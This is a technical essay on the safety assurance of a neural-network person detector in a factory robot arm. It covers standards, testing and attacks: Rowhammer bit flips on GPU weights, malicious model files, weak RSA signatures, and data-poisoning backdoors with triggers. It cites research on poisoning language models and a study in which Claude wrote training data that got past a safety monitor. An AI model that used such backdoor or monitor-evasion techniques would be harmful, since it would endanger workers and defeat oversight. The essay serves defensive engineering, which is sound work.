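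The draft of Part 3 contains a binding annex on confidence in development tools. It covers how developers classify a tool by its use, how they control its versions and how far they can rely on its past record.

IEC divides non-interference between programs that share a computer into spatial and temporal independence. If the arm's controller also keeps production statistics, spatial independence means that the statistics program cannot write to the memory that holds the network's weights. Temporal independence means that it cannot use enough processor time to delay the network's output. Such isolation can also place an AI program at usage level D, and ISO/IEC gives running the program in a sandbox as an example.

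### Why full branch coverage reveals so little

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. For branch coverage, testers check that the tests have taken each possible outcome of every decision in the code. In the program for the blade under its hinged cover, an important decision is whether the cover is open by 5 mm or more. One test at 4 mm and another at 6 mm take both branches, and each also checks part of the requirement.

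The inference software for one layer of a network could look like this:

```
for each neuron:
    sum = 0
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight × input
    if sum < 0:
        sum = 0
```

The code branches on whether another neuron remains, whether another input remains and whether the sum is negative. If at least one neuron has a negative sum and at least one does not, a single image exercises both outcomes of all three decisions and gives 100 per cent branch coverage.

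If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the arm could no longer recognise anyone, but the same image would almost certainly still produce 100 per cent coverage. The result would also be the same if a dishonest annotator had taught the network to ignore people with a particular badge. Because coverage does not distinguish either network from a good one, it is no evidence that the arm will stop.

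Stricter forms of coverage do not solve the problem, because the code contains so few decisions. Many libraries even replace the last one with a single instruction that takes the larger of two numbers. The combination of neurons whose sums are positive distinguishes a person from a pallet. A layer of 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ such combinations, and trying a billion of them every second would take about 585 years. Counting how many neurons have been active at least once is feasible, but a handful of images might activate every neuron while leaving most combinations untested.

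CENELEC sets a precedent for replacing code coverage. For software that engineers design as diagrams, it points out that the usual coverage criteria are specific to certain programming languages, and asks developers to define others that cover every part of the diagram. For a network, the closest equivalent is coverage of the situations in which it must work. ISO/IEC considers this difficult to achieve, but accepts that dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class helps.

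For the arm, the developers might distinguish five postures, four lighting conditions, ten kinds of clothing, three distances and four degrees of concealment. That makes 2,400 combinations, which require 48,000 images at 20 per combination. If the network detects the person in every image, its average performance on such images is probably very good. But for any single combination, such as a kneeling worker in dark clothing under dim light, 20 successes are still compatible with a miss rate of almost one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence. The list also omits any conditions the developers did not think of, which an attacker would look for first.

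Branch coverage is still worthwhile for the inference software itself, because an untested branch may be the one that should stop the arm when an image fails to arrive.

### Why configuration management carries over

CENELEC makes configuration management, the control of versions and changes, mandatory for railway software at every integrity level, including the level below SIL 1. ISO/IEC considers it applicable to AI. It applies to learned components better than most techniques do because recording a file's identity doesn't require understanding its contents.

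A typical record for conventional software includes the source code, the compiler version and the tests. The record for the arm also has to include the images, the annotations, the annotators' instructions, the training settings and the weights. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short value that in practice differs for any two files, can identify each item.

Suppose an arm fails to stop for a kneeling worker. An engineer reads the fingerprint of the weights from the controller and identifies them as version 4, which came from the ninth version of the training data. The engineer finds in the record that one annotator handled most of the images of kneeling people, and a check reveals that he left many of those people unmarked. The engineer can then use the record to list every other version trained on the same images and every factory that uses one.

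The record also helps keep training and test images separate. If the same photograph is in both sets, the network may pass the test because it was trained on that photograph.

Two parts of the technique need adjusting. The first is the assumption that developers can rebuild a program from its stored inputs. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of training steps, such differences can lead to different weights, so the manufacturer has to keep the weights as well as the training inputs.

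Approving changes is the other difficulty. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program by reading the few lines that differ, but two versions of the weights may differ in every number, and the reviewer learns nothing useful from comparing them. Approval of a new version therefore has to rest on impact analysis and new tests.

The records need their own protection against an attacker, just as stored checksums do. The manufacturer can sign them and keep a copy that the people who train the network cannot change.

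### Railways advise against machine learning

CENELEC's EN 50716 is much stricter than TR 5469. Its table of software architecture techniques lists AI and machine learning as "positively Not Recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For software below SIL 1, it makes no recommendation for or against them.

A supplier can still use machine learning but must give the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a related document. The assessor has to accept certain approved combinations of techniques if the supplier applies them correctly. None of these includes machine learning, so the supplier has to persuade the assessor case by case.

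CENELEC bases its position on four problems that it is not confident existing techniques, or those under development, can solve. The training data may be incomplete, testers cannot know what coverage they have achieved, it is hard to confirm that the network has learned the right function, and small deliberate changes to an image can alter the result. The last is a security problem, which CENELEC treats as a reason not to use the technology for safety at all.

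The standard treats much of a learned component as ordinary software. The program that trains the network and the platform that runs it should meet the usual requirements. CENELEC expects developers to keep the existing techniques and add to them for machine learning.

CENELEC released a draft amendment in April 2026 for comment by 26 June. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a distributor's page with much of the text, gives April 2027 as the planned publication date. The amendment adds no technical requirements. It keeps the four problems but removes a remark, from the same passage, that only industries without strict software verification were building AI into products.

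The draft is mainly meant to clear up misunderstandings about development tools. It says the table is for functions that operate on the railway and does not apply directly to support tools. The "Not Recommended" entry would therefore cover a language model that decides whether the track is clear, but not one that a signalling company uses to suggest test cases. For online tools that rely on changing models or data, the draft says developers should record the versions and consider keeping local copies.

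### Road vehicles rely on an argument for each project

Carmakers have more freedom to use machine learning. *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives guidance on AI in vehicle safety functions and does not rule out any particular method. It adapts two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a processor that corrupts the network's output. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing is broken, such as a network that fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain.

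ISO does not explicitly use the classes of TR 5469, although it notes that AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to class I. It also considers detailed requirements impossible to set because the applications vary so widely and the technology is changing so quickly. Developers have to build an assurance argument for each project, supported by evidence such as test results and analyses of the data. The specification has annexes on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning and on how to identify software units within a neural network, which engineers would need to do before applying any technique to a unit.

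*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the approach to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Engineers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system, and revise the requirements or the surrounding design if the AI system cannot meet them. The battery example needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A system with a complex sensor such as a camera must also take ISO 21448 into account, so a car that used the robot arm's detector would have to as well.

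The weakness of this approach is that two manufacturers can set very different thresholds and each present a coherent argument. Chinese and American experts are jointly leading a new international project to add measurable criteria. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports that China's standards authority has approved the start of the work. For automated driving, Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 hours of operation, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems. That is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100 times the SIL 2 limit for dangerous failures, although an "incident" may be much less serious than a dangerous failure.

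## Tampering with the model, its memory and its software

ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes malicious inputs that break the software running a network from those that mislead the network while the software works correctly. Either kind can defeat the robot arm's network. The report's examples of inputs that break software are buffer overflows, where data exceed the memory reserved for them, and integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it. A misleading pattern on a shirt makes the network compute a wrong answer without breaking the software.

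ISO/IEC refers developers to existing security standards, such as IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27001, for inputs that break software, but considers existing standards insufficient for inputs that mislead the model. An attacker can also change the weights directly, in storage or in working memory. Ordinary security measures suit this case too, because a controller can check whether the weights have changed without interpreting them.

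### Why ordinary security practice applies

A model file usually gives the size of each layer so that the loading program can reserve enough memory. Suppose an attacker sends the arm a file with a stated layer size of 65,536 × 65,537 weights. The product is 4,295,032,832, but a 32-bit counter restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295, so the program gets 65,536. It reserves space for that many weights but copies more from the file, and the surplus overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the overwritten data includes addresses that the controller uses to find its next instruction, the attacker may be able to take control of the controller.

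The correct behaviour is easy to specify because the program must reject any file whose layers don't have the expected sizes. One programmer can add the check, another can review it, and a test with the forged file can confirm that it works. Neither programmer needs to know how the network recognises people.

### What one flipped bit can do

Many networks store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

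w = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

A weight of 0.046875 has e = 10, which is 01010 in binary, and f = 512. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes e to 11010, or 26, and the weight to 2¹¹ × 1.5 = 3,072. Flipping only the lowest bit of the fraction changes the original weight to about 0.046906.

The exponent flip multiplies the weight by 65,536. Most weights in a typical network are smaller than 1 and have a highest exponent bit of 0, so almost any of them can grow this much. If the input to this weight is 0.8, its contribution to the neuron's sum rises from 0.0375 to about 2,458. The neuron's other inputs might together contribute between −5 and 5, which is now too little to matter, and the result is passed to all the later layers.

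The largest number this format can hold is 65,504. If a later sum exceeds it, the result becomes infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives "not a number" (NaN). Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false. If the controller stops the arm when the network's score is above 0.45, a NaN score will let the arm keep moving. If the programmer instead allows movement only when the score is 0.45 or less, a NaN score stops the arm. The two rules give the same result for every ordinary number, so normal tests would not reveal which one the programmer used.

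### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip refreshes it many times a second. In an effect called Rowhammer, accessing one row of memory cells very rapidly makes the charge in nearby rows leak faster, and a bit there can flip before the next refresh.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs many neural networks. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation model, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

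They then used four of the flips against five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly with no flip, with a flip in the highest exponent bit, and with a flip in the fraction.

| Network | No flip | Exponent flip | Fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
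| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Flipping one exponent bit made the networks no more accurate than guessing.

The figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts per network, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. But on average, eight attempts were enough to cut a network's accuracy by more than 99 per cent, and all 50 took about half an hour. The same attack did little to networks with 32-bit weights, because none of the flips the researchers had found fell on the highest exponent bit.

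The experiment depended on three favourable conditions: the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the network, error correction was off, and the software that managed the memory immediately reused any space the attacker gave up. A factory is unlikely to rent out its robot arm's GPU, but it might also use the GPU to run a program for production statistics, which an attacker could break into.

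Developers who claim non-interference between two programs usually show that neither can write to the other's memory. This evidence does not rule out a Rowhammer attack, in which the attacking program accesses only its own memory. The attack can change a model's weights even when the access rights are exactly as the developers intended.

### Random faults compared with attacks

Radiation flips bits at random. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which flipping a weight's highest exponent bit could cause significant damage for almost half of a network's weights. If each weight has 16 bits, 1 random flip in 16 hits that bit, so about 1 in 32 would cause such damage. This is a rough estimate, since flips in the other exponent bits can also do harm.

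Even so, random flips can matter at SIL 2. Suppose the arm's network has 10 million weights, which take up 20 megabytes, and a bit somewhere among them flips once in 10,000 hours. The rate of damaging flips is then

10⁻⁴ / 32 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

If each one made the arm miss people, this would be three times the SIL 2 limit. The flip rate is invented for illustration.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) removes most of this risk. A simple version could store every bit four times. If one copy flips, 0000 becomes 0001, and the memory can restore the original because three copies still agree. If two flip, the result is 0011, which is clearly wrong but could have started as either 0000 or 1111. If three flip, the result is 0111, which looks like 1111 with a single error, so the memory "corrects" it to the wrong value. Real codes need far less check data. The A6000 appears to use one byte for every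 16 bytes of data, but it can still only correct one flip and detect two.

Random flips rarely reach those limits. The arm's weights fill 1.25 million groups of 16 bytes, so after one random flip, the chance that the next falls in the same group is about 1 in 1.25 million. Error correction should also stop the 2025 attack, because all eight flips in that study were single ones, which the memory can correct. The researchers found that error correction slows AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent. If the arm's network takes 20 milliseconds per image, this adds at most 2 milliseconds, which is little compared with the half second the arm has to stop. NVIDIA accordingly advised its customers to enable error correction, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

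A stronger attack overcame this defence a year later. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four workstation GPUs with error correction off and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. In the 16 banks they examined, 387 groups of 16 bytes had two flips each and two groups had three. There were so many flips that they often fell close together, which almost never happens at natural rates.

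The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000. In four memory banks, it detected 94 errors that it couldn't correct, about one an hour, and it reported another error as corrected although the data were wrong. Each of the 94 errors shut down every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU, so the arm would have to stop each time.

The GPU also kept computing with the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds after it detected an error. The researchers used this delay, and separately the undetected error, to gain full control of the computer. An attacker with that much control can replace the whole network instead of flipping individual weights.

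The 2026 attack did not work on the newer GPUs tested, or on those with some other types of memory. Later attacks may succeed on these GPUs. On the A6000, the 2025 attack produced an average of two flips per bank, while the 2026 attack produced more than 14,000. Neither study tested an industrial controller, so a manufacturer would need evidence about the memory it uses.

On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA issued a notice about the new attack, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, passed on the advice that neither error correction nor a driver update is a complete defence by itself. NVIDIA also recommends hardware isolation that restricts which parts of the main memory a GPU can reach. This isolation can block or limit the takeover, but Lin and colleagues report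 that the undetected error still let them take control with it switched on.

### Flaws in the software that loads and runs models

Many attackers would prefer an ordinary software flaw to Rowhammer because it is easier to exploit. PyTorch, a common training framework, traditionally saves models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening a model file from an untrusted source can therefore run an attacker's code.

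PyTorch has a setting that is supposed to load only the weights. In April 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially made file run instructions even with this setting on. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and how they are arranged. Loading these files does not run hidden instructions, but the loading program still has to check the layer sizes.

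A pickle file may put the developers' computers at greater risk than the arm, which might run a compiled model and never open such a file. If an engineer downloads and opens a public model to compare it with the arm's network, the file could give an attacker control of the training computer. The attacker could then change the arm's weights before anyone signs them, and every arm would accept the altered weights.

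The programs that run on the GPU can also have flaws. Lin and colleagues cite research in which memory errors in programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPUs, let attackers take over a program and tamper with a model.

The Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in several NVIDIA products, including versions before 1.110.13 of DGX Spark, a small computer for AI work. It gives product names and versions but does not describe the flaws. A company can act on such a warning only if it knows exactly what it has installed. Configuration control would give the arm's manufacturer a list to check against such warnings, provided it also covers operating systems, open-source code and AI tools, as the Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends.

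### Defences in order of use

No single measure protects the weights from the moment the developer signs them until the network uses them. The table lists six defences in roughly the order in which the arm relies on them.

| Defence | Random faults | Attacks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | Detects damage in storage or transit | Stops a substituted or altered file | Changes before signing or after loading |
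| Secure boot | Detects damage to stored software | Stops altered software from starting | Changes while the arm is running |
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flip in a group and detects two | Stops weaker Rowhammer attacks | Three flips in a group, or a program that deliberately writes wrong values |
| Periodic checks of the weights | Detect flips that the memory missed | Detect changes to the working copy, if the attacker cannot alter the check | Changes between two checks |
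| Memory separation | Stops a faulty program from overwriting the weights | Stops other programs from writing to them, and Rowhammer if the separation is physical | Someone who controls the operating system |
| Access control | None | Stops people without permission from running programs or installing models | Stolen passwords and dishonest insiders |

Secure boot protects the software that checks the model's signature. When the arm starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature of the next program. That program checks the operating system, which checks the inference software, which checks the weights. If any check fails, the arm does not start.

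In the last step, the controller should verify the signature before it interprets anything in the model file. If it reads the layer sizes first, a forged file can cause an overflow before the controller detects that the signature is wrong.

If the controller can check one gigabyte per second, a periodic check of the arm's 20 megabytes of weights takes 20 milliseconds, which is most of the 33 milliseconds between images. The controller could instead check a hundredth of the weights after each image, which would take 0.2 milliseconds, but a complete check would then take 100 images, or about 3.3 seconds. This limits how long the arm can run on altered weights, but it can't guarantee a stop within half a second. The check must also read the copy in the graphics memory, because the arm uses that copy and it may be altered even when the copy in the main memory is intact.

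A quicker test can catch severe damage. Between live images, the controller can give the network one stored photograph of a person and one of an empty floor, and stop the arm if either answer is wrong. This immediately catches a network that gives the same answer to every image, but it would miss one altered to ignore only people wearing a particular badge.

Memory separation protects against Rowhammer only if the programs' data are physically apart. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can divide their memory so that different users never share a bank. Lin and colleagues say this would prevent their 2025 attack on another user's model. For the robot arm, moving the statistics program to a separate computer would be simpler, and it would also help with access control because fewer people would need permission to run anything on the arm's GPU.

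### Old signatures on long-lived machines

A factory may keep a robot arm for 20 years, and signed models and secure boot depend on cryptography that the arm's designers chose at the start. RSA, a widely used signature method, relies on it being hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number.

With the primes 3 and 11, the public number is 33. If the public exponent is 3, the private exponent can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign the value 4, the developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves the signature, 16, as the remainder. The arm checks the signature by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves the signed value, 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private exponent and sign any value.

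Older devices often use 1,024-bit RSA numbers, which have about 309 decimal digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the engineer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days. The calculation took about 30 GPU-years, which required roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes two results on 1,024-bit RSA that Google DeepMind published in November 2026. In the first, two AI agents repeated another group's signature forgery in less than four days and cut the computation required from 1,380 to 391 years on a single processor core. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, 391 core-years cost about $34,000. The reduction came mainly from better code and organisation, not from a new way to break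 RSA.

The forgery requires about four billion requests to a service that signs data chosen by the attacker, and it does not reveal the private key. The robot arm only checks signatures, so an attacker would have to target the manufacturer's signing service. At 1,000 requests per second, the attack would take 46 days, and a company that signs one new model a month should notice the extra requests. The attack also fails if the service computes each file's fingerprint itself instead of accepting one from the caller. DeepMind ran the experiment against a software simulation of a signing device, while the earlier group used real hardware.

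DeepMind's second result is a method for factoring, which would give an attacker the private key itself. Factoring one 1,024-bit number directly would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years, or about $44 million to $88 million at the same price. After preparation that costs roughly as much as breaking one key, the new method would cut the cost of each additional number by a factor of about 30. Breaking 100 manufacturers' keys would then cost about 4.3 times as much as breaking one key today (1 + 100/30), instead of 100 times as much. The saving is still theoretical because nobody has implemented the method.

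The second result matters more to a manufacturer that uses one key for thousands of robot arms, because anyone who factors that key can sign altered weights for all of them. Factoring it costs tens of millions of dollars, though the price is falling. Few criminals would spend that much to attack biscuit factories, but a state might do so to attack weapons factories.

The US standards institute NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows people to verify old ones. This is reasonable for a contract from 2008 if other evidence shows its date. The arm has no such evidence, so it can't distinguish a model that the manufacturer signed in 2008 from one that an attacker signed yesterday with the same key.

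Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against DeepMind's methods. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was examining claims at the end of November that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. On 2 December, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the US National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to methods that can withstand quantum computers. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*,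 found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

A new arm should therefore allow its owner to replace both the key and the signature method. For an older arm with a replaceable 1,024-bit key, the manufacturer can send a longer key in an update signed with the old one. It must do this before anyone breaks the old key, because afterwards an attacker could send a replacement key the same way. If the old key is in memory that nobody can rewrite, the owner may have to replace the controller. Until then, the owner can disconnect the arm from the network and have a technician compare the fingerprint of each new model with one the manufacturer supplies separately.

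## Poisoned training data and supplied models

A signature on a model file shows who released it, but an attacker can corrupt the training data before the model exists. Training data takes the place of a written specification, so corrupting it changes the design of the learned component and creates a systematic fault in every robot arm that runs the weights. An annotator's mistake can produce the same kind of fault, but an attacker chooses the conditions in which the fault causes a failure.

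ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls this attack "model poisoning" and treats it as a problem of protecting data collection and training.

### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

Suppose a dishonest annotator wants the arm to ignore anyone who wears a green triangle on the shoulder. He edits the triangle onto people in a few hundred training images and leaves those people unmarked. During training, the loss function penalises the network for reporting a person in these images. It also penalises the network for missing people in thousands of other images. The network can avoid both penalties by treating a green triangle as a sign that nobody is there.

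In a toy version, training produces a neuron with the output

h = max(0, 5g − 4)

where g measures, from 0 to 1, how closely anything in the image resembles the triangle. The network gives a clearly visible person a score of 0.9 − 0.8h, and the arm stops if the score is above 0.45. Ordinary clothing never raises g above 0.6, so h is 0, the score is 0.9 and the arm stops. The triangle itself has g = 1, which makes h equal to 1 and lowers the score to 0.1. The arm keeps moving.

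In a real network, the same behaviour may be spread over many neurons, none of which has a label explaining what it does.

### Why acceptance tests miss the trigger

The manufacturer now tests the network on 48,000 images of people in different postures, clothes and lighting. None contains a green triangle, so h is 0 every time and the poisoned network gives the same answers as a network without that neuron. Testing on more images without the triangle would not reveal any difference.

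Suppose that before testing, the manufacturer believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the network has this backdoor. A poisoned network is as likely to pass the tests as an otherwise identical clean one, so by Bayes' rule the chance is still 1 in 1,000 however many tests the network passes.

The usual statistics remain correct, but they apply only to images like those in the test. Three million successes in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that the average miss rate on such images was below one in a million. ISO/IEC notes that such statistics depend on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in operation. That condition fails when someone wearing the triangle walks up to the arm. Even if this happens only once a year, the rate of dangerous failures is more than 100 times the SIL 2 limit.

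ISO/IEC suggests including rare but serious events in the data more often than they occur naturally. This works for people lying on the floor, because testers know that people sometimes fall. To do the same for a backdoor, they would have to guess its trigger. A sticker made of 10 × 10 black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

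Testers could still discover the backdoor by chance, since a network may also react to marks that resemble the trigger. The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends some checks with altered or unexpected inputs. Adding a few hundred images with assorted badges, stickers and hats to the arm's tests would take little effort, although a pass would rule out few triggers other than the marks in those images.

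The test images should also come from a different source than the training images. If the dishonest annotator handles both sets and leaves triangle wearers unmarked in both, the test counts every missed wearer as a correct answer. The Institution recommends independent training and test data, possibly with separate teams, mainly so that developers notice when a model has fitted its training data too closely. The same separation would prevent one annotator from corrupting both sets.

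### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes the effect of a few bad examples on a language model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

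With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Using 100 documents was not enough. Similarly, when the researchers gave an existing model further training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

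The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. The number of poisoned samples required could also be quite different for a network that detects people in images.

If the arm's network did behave similarly, collecting more images would make the poisoned ones harder to find. If 250 of 25,000 images were poisoned, or 1 per cent, a random check of 300 would probably find at least one. If the same number were poisoned among 2.5 million, the manufacturer would have to check about 30,000 images for the same chance.

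### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these answers, which contained only numbers. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the questions mentioned Michael.

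The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the number task with the name, so training cannot tell which of the two goes with German and mostly attributes it to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model expresses this as

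L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present, as a fraction of its full strength. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

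Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3 per cent without clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data (q = 0), it stays at 3 per cent. Because the constants are illustrative, the closeness of 76 per cent to the measured 72 per cent doesn't confirm the theory. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

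An image experiment in the same study is closer to the robot arm. A small network that sorted handwritten digits received further training on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch in that corner.

| Training data | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 that the network classified as 7 |
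|---|---|
| Poisoned set alone | 9.8% |
| With 9,000 more clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| With 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the patch, the network trained with the extra images of 0 to 4 classified at most 0.3 per cent of the test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. The last row shows that more data alone did not cause the increase.

The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without clean data. In this experiment, the clean images mainly spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned. In the equivalent case for the arm, an annotator poisons only images of standing people, but the triangle also hides people who are kneeling. Handwritten digits are much simpler than photographs of a factory, so the percentages do not apply to the arm.

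The experiments still show a weakness in auditing data by training a trial network on each supplier's images separately and accepting every batch that seems harmless, as a manufacturer might do. A batch could have a different effect when combined with the rest of the training data, so the manufacturer also has to examine the network trained on the full set.

The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch always had plenty of clean data, which is why the two studies may seem to disagree about it. Both studies found that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists. Neither study supports the idea that a data set is safe because only a tiny percentage of it could be poisoned.

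### Protecting and checking the data

ISO/IEC recommends configuration control for data throughout a model's life, including records of the data's origin, access rights and quality. It also suggests applying failure mode and effects analysis to the training process, which means examining how each step could go wrong. The analysis is meant to find sources of bias and other limitations, but the arm's developers could also use it to consider who might cause each failure deliberately.

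The manufacturer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each image before sending it to the annotation firm. This lets the manufacturer detect whether an annotator has edited a photograph to add a trigger, such as a green triangle. However, the annotator can still choose a trigger that already appears in the images, such as a cleaning company's logo, and leave everyone who wears it unmarked.

Records of origin help after someone has discovered a problem, but they don't show that a source was honest. If the number of poisoned images matters more than the percentage, limiting each annotator's share of the data would not help much, because an annotator who marks 500 images a day could poison 250 in half a day.

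Access rights keep unauthorized people from changing the data, but the annotator needs access to do his job. ISO/IEC warns that training on computers rented from a third party increases the risk, and that encrypting data to protect trade secrets is not enough. Someone who controls those computers could add poisoned images during training without changing the stored data set. The manufacturer could not reliably detect this by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because honest training runs can also produce different weights.

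Having two people annotate every image is expensive but effective against a single dishonest annotator, because the other annotator will normally mark the people he leaves out. If two of 20 annotators are working together and software assigns each image to a random pair, the two will get the same image only about once in 190 times. Of 1,000 images that contain the trigger, they could mislabel about five without anyone disagreeing.

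However, a poisoned image can have a correct label. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which images contained a trigger but kept their true labels. The attackers weakened the images' natural features so that the network relied on the trigger instead. For the arm, such an image could be a blurred photograph of an empty floor with a green triangle lying on it. An annotator would be right to label it as empty, and checking the label would find no error.

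**Automatic screening.** Developers of language models also use monitors, programs that screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write data that would pass such a monitor and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor. It succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

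The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since few outsiders could practise against a company's own monitor. An attacker would also have little room to invent content in photographs of a factory floor. But if the annotation firm had a copy of the manufacturer's checking software, a dishonest employee could try out poisoned batches until one passed. This is a practical reason to follow the Institution's advice to keep data sets and training methods confidential.

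### Pruning and retraining

Other defences work on the finished network. One is pruning, which removes neurons that contribute little. ISO/IEC describes a version of pruning as a defence against attacks on training. In this version, developers run clean images through the network, remove the neurons with the lowest activity, test the network again and repeat.

Pruning would work perfectly on the toy network. The triangle neuron outputs 0 on every clean image, so it would be among the first neurons removed. Without it, a person wearing the triangle scores 0.9 and the arm stops.

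A real backdoor may use neurons that also have a legitimate purpose, such as recognising green safety vests, and these would remain active on clean images. Pruning can also make the system less safe. If the clean images show nobody lying on the floor, a neuron that detects fallen workers looks as idle as the triangle neuron. The developers might remove both, and their tests would not reveal the loss if the test images also lacked fallen workers.

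ISO/IEC suggests combining pruning with light retraining on data that the developers themselves protect. Retraining alone may not be enough, as the toy network shows. Standard training methods adjust a neuron of this type only on images that activate it. Clean images never activate the triangle neuron, so retraining could improve the rest of the network and leave the backdoor unchanged.

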